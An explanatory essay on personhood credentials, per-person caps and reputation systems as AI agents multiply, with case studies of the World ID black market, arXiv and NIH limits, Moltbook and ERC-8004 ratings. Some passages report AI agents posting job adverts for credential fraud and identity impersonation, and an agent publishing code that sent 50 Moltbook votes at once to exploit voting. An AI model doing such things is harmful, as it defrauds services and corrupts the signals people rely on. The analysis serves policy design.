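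Some participants may not have been free to refuse. An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part. The researchers could not tell whether anyone paid the children or whether they thought it was a game, and Idena accepted correct answers in either case.

### The trade in World IDs

World's credentials were sold on the black market before the company, then called Worldcoin, launched its cryptocurrency. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reports that people in China were paying as little as $30 for IDs based on iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. Worldcoin acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which people took payment to sign up and send their IDs to a third party's app. About 1.7 million people had enrolled by then.

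Worldcoin adjusted its in-person sign-up and replaced fixed QR codes with changing ones, which presumably made it harder to enrol with a code sent by a distant buyer. People could also reclaim an ID by having an Orb scan them again. The company admitted that these precautions did not fully prevent collusion.

The trade in Worldcoin accounts continued. Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024) describes an alleged operation in which three men recruited people to open Worldcoin accounts and then took over the accounts in exchange for cash. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones and warned the public that anyone who sells an account will be liable if the buyer uses it for crime. The Straits Times' *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reports that seven people were under investigation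 a month later. The police were using a law against unlicensed payment services, which is better suited to prosecuting dealers than people who each lend one ID.

Prices may have fallen far since 2023. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT found websites selling verified accounts for as little as $0.50 in April 2026. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* also reports his claim of a black market. The 50-cent accounts may not be comparable with the $30 IDs, however, because a listed price doesn't show that an account still works or that its buyer could use it for anything beyond collecting cryptocurrency.

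AI agents can now look for credential sellers themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where agents can post jobs for people. On 20 February 2026 it displayed 303 job adverts. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software, although a person may have been behind some of them. Eight adverts involved credential and account fraud, at a median of $13 per worker, and one of these sought up to 100 workers. Four adverts that involved identity impersonation offered a median of $60 an hour.

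Advertisers offered these prices, but many may never have paid them. Of 37 adverts marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling the job. Still, the 303 adverts drew almost 51,000 applications, so many people wanted this kind of work.

### When renting pays

A rental needs a price that suits both sides. The seller wants more than the arrangement costs them in time, lost use and risk. The buyer wants to pay less than the identity will earn, after the expense of finding and managing the seller. A deal is therefore possible when:

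gain per identity > seller's cost + buyer's cost of recruiting and managing

The table shows what would be left after $10 in rent, before the buyer's other costs. All the figures are invented, though $10 is within the range of reported prices.

| Use of one rented identity | Gain | Left after $10 rent |
|---|---|---|
| Four concert tickets, each resold at a $60 profit | $240 | $230 |
| A month of forum adverts, five a day, earning $1 each | $150 | $140 |
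| A free trial worth $5 | $5 | −$5 |
| A month of forum adverts, five a day, earning one cent each | $1.50 | −$8.50 |

A $10 rent is enough to deter abuse of the free trial but not ticket scalping. It also deters cheap spam on the forum, because the cap of five posts a day means a spammer can spread the rent over only 150 posts. The hall has less room to tighten its limit. If it sold each person only one ticket, a rented identity would still bring in $60, and couples could no longer buy their seats together.

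To buy 500 tickets, the scalper would need 125 people. Renting their identities would cost $1,250, against a resale profit of $30,000. These figures cast doubt on the World engineer's claim that payment and verification together stop hoarding. Verification still makes scalping harder, since the scalper has to find that many people and trust them not to report him.

Making credentials unprofitable to rent does not protect a vote. A candidate's supporters may be willing to lose money on each credential they rent, and in a close poll they may need only a few.

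### Making a bought credential unreliable

Expiry dates and the right to reclaim a credential both discourage outright sale. If credentials expire after a month, a dealer who bought 1,000 of them has to find the same 1,000 people again. If sellers can reclaim their IDs at an Orb, a careful buyer won't pay much in advance. World's engineer says the new World ID also lets people replace their keys and recover accounts, which could similarly let sellers take back what they sold.

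These defences can stop accounts from being permanently sold in bulk, but they do little to prevent a one-hour rental on the morning of a ticket sale. Idena's stake and repeated puzzles similarly discouraged sales but left operators free to hire people for each session.

Recovery also has to be hard enough that people can't use it to get extra credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that if someone can too easily revoke a credential and get another, the issuer may no longer be able to limit them to one.

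Repeated face checks require the enrolled person to take part each time, so a buyer who has lost touch with the seller cannot use the credential. World's upgraded ID includes a "human continuity" feature to confirm that the same person is present across sessions, according to Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents*. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that World acknowledges in its white paper that face checks on a user's phone are limited, because nobody can be certain that the phone is running the right software or receiving genuine camera images.

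Even a perfect check adds little to what a scalper pays to rent a credential if the seller cooperates. If a check takes a minute and the seller wants $3 an hour, each one costs the scalper five cents. Frequent checks would be a greater nuisance to honest people, whose agents could no longer work while they slept.

### What the seller stands to lose

Porcelli relies mainly on the seller's quota to limit renting. Each person gets a fixed number of tokens per period, so renting one out leaves them one fewer to use. In the strictest version, each person can appear only once on any website in that period, so a seller and a buyer could never both use the seller's credential there. These limits keep one person from supplying a whole account farm.

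A limit of one allowance per person deters people from lending or selling theirs only to the extent that they wanted the access themselves. A fan who sells a concert allowance gives up a chance to see the band, but a seller who lives on another continent loses nothing. The limit also isn't secure yet. Porcelli notes that European identity wallets let users delete the pseudonym an issuer knows them by and create another, so a person could collect a second allowance by presenting their identity data again.

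Lasting bans also do little to deter people who don't value the access they would lose. Suppose a seller values future access to a hall's ticket sales at $50 and has a 10% chance of losing it by renting out their credential. The expected loss is $5, so the seller will ask for at least $5 more. Someone who never intended to buy a ticket will ask for nothing extra. Because the seller's pseudonym differs at each service, the ban won't apply elsewhere. A ban across services would be a stronger deterrent, but services would have to link people's activity to enforce it. It could also shut a victim of theft or coercion out of much of the web.

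Choudhuri and colleagues add credentials that people issue to one another as a record of reputation and real-world dealings. A service that required these could turn away recruits with no established relationships. But a recruit with real friends could still rent out her identity, and members of a farm could vouch for one another. Fear of losing friends' trust might stop some sellers, but the framework prevents people's activity in different settings from being linked, so their friends would probably never find out. Requiring relationship credentials would therefore make suitable recruits harder to find, which would raise the price of identities but not end the trade.

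### Finding the buyer or removing the profit

Someone who buys credentials in bulk usually has to collect the proceeds somewhere. Operators on Idena were detectable because they gathered rewards from many accounts, and a ticket seller could similarly look for many buyers who share a payment card or delivery address. The researchers could trace the payments on Idena because its transactions were public. Anonymous credentials are designed to hide such links between people, and Ohlhaver and colleagues expect future operators to disguise their transactions once detection carries a penalty.

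Idena also gave each declared pool a single vote, regardless of its size. In May 2022, independent accounts made up 27% of the network but held about 89% of the votes. Rewards still went to each account, so operators were willing to give up votes to run their pools more cheaply. The rule could not have reduced the power of an undeclared pool.

The hall could also make the tickets worthless to a reseller by tying each order to the buyer's credential and admitting the group only if that person comes to the door and passes a face check. The scalper's 125 recruits would then have to attend the concert, and the bulk trade would probably collapse. Fans who fell ill couldn't give their tickets to a friend, though the hall could offer to buy the tickets back at the original price. A forum or online poll has no later point at which to make this check, because a post or vote from a rented account takes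 effect as soon as it arrives.

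## Whether a cap per person is fair and effective

If nobody rents out an account and the forum counts all 10,000 of its members correctly, it could limit each member to, say, ten posts a day, whether or not an agent writes them. This cap would replace the limit that human effort used to impose. Adler and colleagues recommend rate limits of this kind on each personhood credential. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that a similar limit on scientific papers holds productive people to the pace of an older way of working.

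### Equal shares of a larger total

Suppose a forum has 10,000 members who write an average of five posts a day each, and it caps each member at ten. If 1% of members use agents that always post up to the cap, the agents write 1,000 posts a day and everyone else writes 49,500. The agents' share is about 2%, compared with half without a cap. But if every member uses such an agent, the forum carries 100,000 posts a day, so members have equal shares but twice as much to read as before.

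If members who don't delegate post five times a day and a fraction *p* delegate, then:

total posts = 10,000 × (5 + p × (cap − 5))

The table gives the daily total for several caps. The last column uses the uncapped agents from the original example, which post 500 times a day.

| Members who delegate | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 50 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 50,500 | 54,500 | 99,500 |
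| 10% | 50,000 | 55,000 | 95,000 | 545,000 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |

A cap of five keeps the old total only because every member of this forum already posts five times a day. In most real forums, a few people write a lot and the rest mainly read. If the average member posted once a day and the busiest posted five times, the old total would be 10,000. A cap of five would not stop anyone who posts by hand, but agents could still raise the total to 50,000. In general:

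largest possible growth = cap ÷ old average

A forum that wants to keep its old volume of posts has to set the cap near the average per person, which would silence its most active members for much of the day. A cap high enough to spare them would limit any one person's influence but do little to control the total number of posts.

### Two papers a month on arXiv

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, now has a cap of this kind. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went far beyond it. Submissions then doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter month generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers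 per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. The rule covers every subject, and arXiv calls it a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

arXiv defends the cap as fair to other authors. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can then wait days or weeks.

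In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. There is no sign yet that the cap has reduced the total, but one month is too little to judge the policy, since submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen further without the cap.

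If each person can submit at most two papers, 42,152 submissions must come from at least 21,076 people. The cap does not limit how many people submit, so it would not stop many people from each sending one paper with no technical content. AI may be increasing the number of submitters too. In October 2025, arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that the surge came mainly from new submitters rather than long-time contributors. He described asking a chatbot on his son's phone how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content, along with instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

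Another finding suggests that heavy users don't fully explain the growth. In an analysis Ginsparg collaborated on, scientists who apparently used AI to write posted 33% more papers than those who didn't, according to Gizmodo. If everyone used AI and that difference held, output would rise by a third rather than double. However, newer tools may have a larger effect. Newcomers may also account for less of the growth now, because since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

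Co-authors can also get round the cap by taking turns to submit, because it counts only the person who submits the paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi reports that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate. A group of five can therefore post ten papers a month without breaking the rule, whether it is a busy laboratory or a business that sells authorship of worthless papers. Counting every author would close this gap, but a student could then be unable to post their only paper because a supervisor had already reached the cap.

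Avasthi argues that the cap mostly burdens the wrong people, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. A paper withdrawn before arXiv announces it doesn't count toward the limit of two a month, but a rejected paper does, so authors have a reason to hold back unusual work. Some of this unfairness comes from counting by month. A researcher who finishes a paper every two weeks can post 24 a year, but one who finishes only three in a year, all in June, has to wait to post the third. Letting people carry over a few unused submissions would help the second researcher without raising anyone's yearly limit.

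### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, uses a yearly limit instead. Its August 2025 policy allows each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, at most six applications per calendar year (NIH 2025). Training and conference grants are exempt. Some investigators had used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in one round, which NIH thought could unfairly strain its review process. The policy also bars applications that AI has substantially developed, because NIH does not consider these the applicant's original ideas.

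NIH's limit is harder than arXiv's to avoid by submitting under a colleague's name. It applies to everyone named as a principal investigator, including those who lead a project jointly. A scientist who has reached the limit can put a colleague's name on the next application, but that colleague would then lead the project and control the grant.

The limit of six applications affects few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 applicants, 13 sent ten each and the other 987 sent two each, for a total of 2,104. A limit of six would remove 52 applications, or about 2.5%. If AI then led the other 987 to send 3% more, the total would exceed 2,104.

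Applications have reached record numbers. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) gives 33,640 for the May 2026 funding round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, excluding those from small businesses. To cope, most review panels will discuss 30–35% of applications instead of the usual half. NIH does not say why the numbers rose. A gap in federal funding in autumn 2025 disrupted its review meetings, and scientists may also apply more often when they expect to be turned down. The figures show that reviewers can be overwhelmed even with a limit per person, but not that the limit failed at its narrower purpose of stopping one person from sending 40 applications.

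NIH has also consulted on limiting how many research grants one scientist may hold at once (*What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026). Unlike a limit on applications, a limit on grants held means that a scientist who already has the maximum gains nothing by sending more applications.

### Effort as a sign of how much people care

Effort slowed people down, but it also showed what they cared about, as when someone spent an evening writing to the council about a new road.

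Suppose a road would affect 1,000 residents, and stopping it is worth between $0 and $20 to each of them, spread evenly. If writing a letter takes time that a resident values at $18, only residents who value stopping the road at more than $18 will write. The council gets 100 letters, from people who value stopping it at $19 on average. If an agent can write the letter for 20 cents, 990 people send one, and the average falls to about $10. The council can no longer tell from the letters which 100 residents care most. A cap of one letter per person would not help, because nobody sent more than one.

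A cap can restore part of the signal if it makes people choose. An author with five papers and two places will probably submit the best two, and Avasthi reports that arXiv hopes for this. That choice shows which of her papers she values most, but not whether she values them more than another author values his. A cap also has no effect on people who would never have reached it.

Effort was never a fair measure, because an evening is harder to spare for a parent with two jobs than for someone who is retired. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) found that after the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effects were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Applications fell by only 10%, which suggests that the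 extra effort did not mainly discourage people who would have been refused. An agent that fills in the forms could bring some eligible people back, so more applications to a benefits office may be a sign that the system is working better.

Even before AI agents, the effort of filing complaints did not always stop one household from dominating. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) reports that Washington's Reagan National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints in 2015, and that 6,852 of them, almost 19 a day, came from a single house. A cap of one counted complaint per household per day would have limited that house to 365.

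A cap per person suits complaints that serve as a rough count of how many people a problem affects. It suits appeals much less. If an office wrongly stops a woman's housing payments and her disability benefit, she has two valid appeals, and it would be unjust to refuse the second because she has used her allowance. Public comments fall in between. Allowing one comment per verified person would keep out comments sent under invented names or in the names of real people without their consent. The Federal Communications Commission received millions of both kinds in 2017. But if a million real people each had an agent write one comment, the cap would admit every comment, and officials would still have to search them for new arguments.

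### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

Caps suit ticket sales better than forums because the number of seats is fixed. If a hall sells 500 tickets and allows four per person, at least 125 people will get some.

In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, known as the BOTS Act, gives such limits legal force. It prohibits circumventing the technology a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It also prohibits reselling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. Despite the Act's name, the prohibition doesn't mention bots. Ana's agent can buy four tickets without exceeding the limit, but it may break the law if it bypasses the queue to get them.

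The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act along with the states, sued the broker Key Investment Group in August 2025. It alleged that the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. That is fewer than six tickets per account on average, so a limit on each account alone would not have stopped the purchase. The seller would also have had to know that one buyer was behind all 49 accounts.

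A cap also doesn't determine which fans get seats. Tickets have usually gone to buyers who were fast or willing to wait in an online queue. When agents do the waiting, the buyers with the fastest software get the tickets. A lottery removes the advantage of speed by giving each verified person one entry and drawing the winners after entries close. It still requires a limit per person, since someone with 100 entries would have about 100 times the chance of winning.

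A lottery cannot show how much people want tickets, as queuing did. Suppose 1,000 devoted fans would have queued, and the hall now draws 125 winners who may buy four tickets each. With only those fans in the draw, each has a 12.5% chance. If agents enter another 9,000 people who are only mildly interested, the chance drops to 1.25%, and most winners will be people who would not have queued. The hall could take full payment from everyone when they enter the draw and refund those who lose. That would discourage people who don't much want to go, but also those who can't spare the money for a few weeks. It wouldn't discourage a scalper, who expects to resell the tickets.

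### Deposits and judging quality

A forum could require a deposit for each post and return it unless the post turns out to be spam. Unlike a nonrefundable fee, this would cost well-behaved members little. If moderators wrongly reject 1% of an honest member's posts and rightly reject 90% of a spammer's, a $5 deposit costs the honest member five cents per post on average and the spammer $4.50.

But someone has to read the posts to decide who gets the money back, and readers' time is what the forum is short of. It could check a random sample instead:

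expected cost per post = share checked × chance of rejection × deposit

If moderators check one post in ten, the spammer's expected cost falls to 45 cents. Raising the deposit to $50 would bring it back to $4.50, but a member who posted five times a day would then have to deposit $250 daily. Deposits are even harder to justify for complaints against a public body, because that body would decide whether to keep the complainant's money.

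Judging papers on quality seems fairer than limiting their number, since a researcher with three good papers could post all three. Dietterich announced a quality-based penalty in May 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote, such as references to papers that don't exist. The penalty applies to careless authors regardless of how many papers they submit. It misses papers that have real references but no worthwhile content, and those take the most time to identify. Ginsparg told Singh that moderators used to rely on a quick look at each paper, but that fluent AI writing can hide missing steps from anyone who doesn't follow the argument closely.

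Avasthi would rather have machines do more of the checking. Authors would attach their data, code and version history, software would test whether the statistics can be reproduced from the data, and well-documented papers would go through quickly. This is promising for experimental work but offers less for a philosophical argument or a forum post, where there is little to check except the text.

Screening for quality also stops helping when nearly everything is good enough. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports on Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon's study of 12 research funders. Applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, and the share below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. As a rough illustration that ignores the different starting years, a funder that received 1,000 applications and rejected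 20% at this stage would have 800 left to compare. With 1,570 applications and a 5% rejection rate, it would have almost 1,500.

Rees and Wilsdon cannot yet say exactly how much of the change is due to AI. If the change continues, they expect reviewers will have to make largely arbitrary choices, and they propose giving more weight to applicants' earlier work than to their written proposals. That would make applications harder to mass-produce, but it would favour people with long records. A lottery among the applications that pass the threshold would at least make the arbitrariness open and give each application an equal chance. The British Academy has awarded small research grants this way since 2022.

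### Equal caps with unequal agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they have one, how capable it is, and how many they can run. The paper argues that these differences go beyond earlier gaps in access to technology because agents are delegates rather than tools. A person can hand over many goals at once, and one person's agents can compete directly with another's.

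A cap on posts or applications deals with only part of the third difference. It stops someone with fifty agents from submitting more than someone with one, but not from doing more work before submitting. Suppose a forum allows each member ten posts a day, and one draft in 100 is outstanding. A member whose agent writes ten drafts and posts them all has about a 10% chance of posting anything outstanding. A member who can pay for 1,000 drafts, and has a way to pick the best, can expect to post ten outstanding ones. The cap makes members compete on the number of drafts instead of the number of posts, and the forum can't see the drafts.

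Better agents may also get better results from the same number of actions. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when agents of unequal ability negotiate, the weaker one predictably does worse. If two people each have one chance to bargain with a landlord, the person with the weaker agent may pay more rent, and a cap on messages won't change that. The paper lists two remedies suggested by others: giving everyone a basic agent, or having agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second would be difficult in a rental market, since tenants can't choose a landlord by the quality of the landlord's software.

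Some of this inequality predates agents, because wealthy people have long hired lawyers and assistants to write for them. Sharp and colleagues think agents could reduce existing divides as well as deepen them. The largest gains may go to people who previously had no help, such as a tenant who writes poorly in the local language and can now send a clear complaint. A cap of ten complaints a month would not hinder her, but a rule against agents or a fee for each complaint might stop her from complaining at all.

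## What a reputation describes when agents earn it

A cap limits how much each person's agents can do, but customers and readers also want to know how well an agent is likely to do it. Services have usually relied on ratings to show this, but a rating helps only if whoever earned it also acts next time. Within minutes, an agent's owner can replace its model or copy, sell or delete the agent.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

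In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens to reputation when people can change names freely. In their model, members of an online community meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 points and the other loses 1. After every round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

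When names are permanent, members can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheat can collect 2 points and come back as an apparent newcomer. The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues": established members treat them badly for a while. A veteran who cheats another veteran then gains one extra point, but has to start again as a newcomer and lose a point in the next round instead of earning one. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average, provided that the veteran has at least an even chance of staying for another round.

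Honest newcomers suffer because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large community can't do substantially better than distrusting newcomers if some members are malicious or occasionally make mistakes. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers and agree to stop cooperating forever after the first offence, but then a single accidental error would end all cooperation.

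They give the example of an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. After members discovered that a girl had deceived them for months, the group began checking that people really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. Agents could make such suspicion of newcomers much more common. A person might join a few such groups in a lifetime, but an owner can launch a new agent for every task, and each one starts without a history.

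### What a score could attach to

Suppose Ana uses an agent to sell translations on an online service. The service could add each customer's rating to a record for Ana, the agent, the AI model or the operator that runs the software. It could also keep a record for one combination of person, agent and model version. The table shows how each of four events would affect each type of record.

| Score attached to | Model is replaced | Agent is copied | Agent is sold | One of twenty agents misbehaves |
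|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Old ratings remain | Copies share the record | Seller keeps the ratings | The other nineteen hide it |
| Agent | Old ratings remain | A copy can start with a clean record | Buyer gets the ratings | Owner can discard it |
| Model | New record starts | Copies share the record | Nothing changes | Other customers' agents hide it |
| Operator | Old ratings remain | Copies share the record | Changes only if the buyer switches operator | Other customers' agents hide it |
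| Person, agent and version together | New record starts | A copy can start with a clean record | New record starts | Owner can discard it |

No row works well for all four, partly because customers want to know different things. The model's record is probably the best evidence of how well the agent translates from Polish, while Ana's own record is better evidence of whether she will refund a bad translation.

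The sale of agents is a practical problem for ERC-8004, the public registry standard for agents. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), each registered agent is a token that its owner can transfer. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the buyer keeps the ratings because they are attached to the agent's number. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which less skilled traders buy the names of more skilled ones. A good name is then weaker evidence of skill, though not worthless.

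Customers may find it even harder to notice that an owner has replaced the model. Xia and colleagues' formal description of an agent includes a reference to the underlying model, but allows that the model may be opaque. Ana could switch to a cheaper model and keep selling using the ratings the old one earned.

### Nineteen good agents and one bad one

Now suppose that Ana runs twenty agents. Nineteen earn 100 good ratings each, and the other earns 100 bad ones:

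pooled score = 1,900 ÷ 2,000 = 95%

This is accurate for a customer who gets one of the twenty agents at random, but it badly misleads a customer dealing with the bad agent, whose record is 0%.

Separate scores expose the bad agent, but Ana can delete it and launch a replacement with no ratings. If customers are willing to trust new agents, she can always use one disposable agent to cheat while the other nineteen keep their good ratings.

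A service that knows which agents are Ana's can show both scores and keep the ratings of deleted agents in her total. If she goes through ten bad agents this way and the good ones get no more ratings, her total falls to 1,900 ÷ 2,900, or 66%. She could still protect it with easy work, because nineteen good ratings for $1 jobs and one bad rating for a $500 job also average 95%. If the service weights ratings by the price of each job, her score is 19 ÷ 519, or less than 4%.

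Counting the bad agent against Ana is fair if she told it to cheat or ignored complaints. It is less fair if an attacker hijacked the agent, though customers may still want to know that her agents are easy to hijack.

### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and earn a score called karma. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the site's database exposed and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could have registered a million agents with a simple script.

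De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only about 185,000 of those agents, roughly 12% of the registered total, had posted or commented by 6 October 2026.

If each agent can vote, someone with 88 agents has 88 votes. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that Moltbook promoted a one-agent-per-human rule, but the researchers easily opened extra accounts, which supplied 14 of the 35 upvotes on one of their posts.

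The largest vote counts are harder to explain. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) observed 27,269 agents over nine days and found a top post with 730,718 upvotes, about 27 per observed agent. Silent agents could have cast the rest only if almost half of all registered agents had upvoted that post. A software fault is another possible explanation. One agent published code that exploited the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, much as two simultaneous payments can overspend one balance. Wiz also found that outsiders could alter the site's data, and questioned the integrity of votes and karma from that period. The totals therefore can't show how much of the distortion came from people who owned many agents.

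The evidence of shared control is clearer. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it, such as numbered names, duplicate posts and matching hours of activity, in 13.7% of agents. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which is some evidence against that. Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. If Li is right, one person was behind what looked like three popular authors. The four accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5%.

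Karma may not describe the agents' own conduct. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, so Li measured how regularly accounts posted. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to suggest that the agent was acting alone. Another 54.8% were so irregular that Li attributes their posts to human prompting. Timing is indirect evidence, since technical problems can also make an agent post irregularly.

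*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) calls karma a robust indicator of trust among agents because its correlation with follower numbers is 0.43. But that correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation, and an owner with many agents can use them to supply both votes and followers. One agent in the database that Wiz examined had 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

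Coordinated support may well get a post more attention. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared posts that several agents had acted on almost simultaneously with similar posts that lacked such bursts. The posts with bursts received about six times as much early interaction and appeared about 3.4 times as often in the feeds the researchers sampled. Some of them may have done better because they were more interesting.

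Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, a Meta executive described a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". A reliable link of that kind would let the site count one vote per owner, but it wouldn't show whether the owner or the agent had written a post.

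### Ratings in ERC-8004 registries

Ratings matter more where agents sell services. Xiong and colleagues examined the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
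| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To find Sybils, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the one that first funded it, and grouped reviewers with a common source. This method could wrongly group strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange. But reviewers in the largest groups also went from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like the work of a script than of independent customers.

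The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the wallet's address, so an owner can submit a rating from a new wallet. The registry also doesn't require reviewers to have bought anything. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a payment record nor a link to a task.

Even if every rating had to be between 0 and 100, an owner could raise an agent's average by adding perfect scores:

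perfect ratings needed = existing ratings × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target)

An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, which cost about a quarter of a cent on Base. At that price, Ana could outweigh her bad agent's 100 ratings with 1,900 fake good ones for $5.13.

The registry doesn't limit ratings to that range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The standard warns against simple averages and leaves users to choose which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet.

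Software probably writes many of these ratings. The 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain submitted an average of 387 each, and some of their labels looked like placeholders. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some operators may only have wanted the registry to look active. The data show that programs submit ratings in bulk, but they don't show how well an agent would judge a service it had really bought.

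### Remedies and their costs

Xiong and colleagues would replace the average with a median or something similar, so that one extreme rating can't determine the result. They would also require proof of a payment or completed task. That would stop the cheapest fakes, but Ana could pay her own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. They therefore propose limiting each principal's influence, which requires the registry to identify which wallets belong to the same person.

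A buyer can also limit the damage from a false score by capping how much it spends with each seller. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, points out that a reputation system doesn't limit how much a buyer who relies on it can lose.

**Inherited ratings.** A new agent could start with its principal's record, which would gradually matter less as the agent earned its own. For example, the service could count the principal's average as 20 ratings:

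score = (20 × principal's average + agent's good ratings) ÷ (20 + agent's ratings)

If Ana's average is 95%, her new agent starts at 95%. Ten bad ratings would reduce its score to 63%, and 100 would reduce it to 16%. If the service pooled all her agents' ratings, those 100 bad ratings would only lower the score from 95% to 90%. People would then have to build trust only once, rather than again for each agent. But the service would have to link all of a person's agents, and a good record would make that person's credential more valuable to rent.

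**Deposits.** Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, which let a community trust newcomers because a new name costs money. They objected that a fee excludes people who would gain little from joining. A refundable deposit is less of a burden, but it has to exceed what a cheat could take before bad ratings appear. If a cheat could take $500, a student who translates a few letters a month may not be able to afford the deposit. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could also put up a stake and lose it if a dispute goes against them. Somebody would have to judge the disputes, and many honest customers might not bother to leave a rating if they had to risk money.

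A service could start a new rating history whenever an agent's model changes, so that old ratings don't describe a different system. This would also discard useful evidence, since an agent that gets one rating a day and a new model every three months would never have more than about 90 ratings in its current history. If Ana could choose when to update, she could shed a bad record by updating, so the service would need to keep earlier versions' ratings visible. It would also need evidence of which model ran, and for a model on an AI company's servers, that would usually be the company's word.

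Friedman and Resnick preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, an early relative of the personhood credential. It gives each person one permanent pseudonym for a whole area of online life, such as a set of related support groups, so someone expelled from one group can't join another in the set under a new name.

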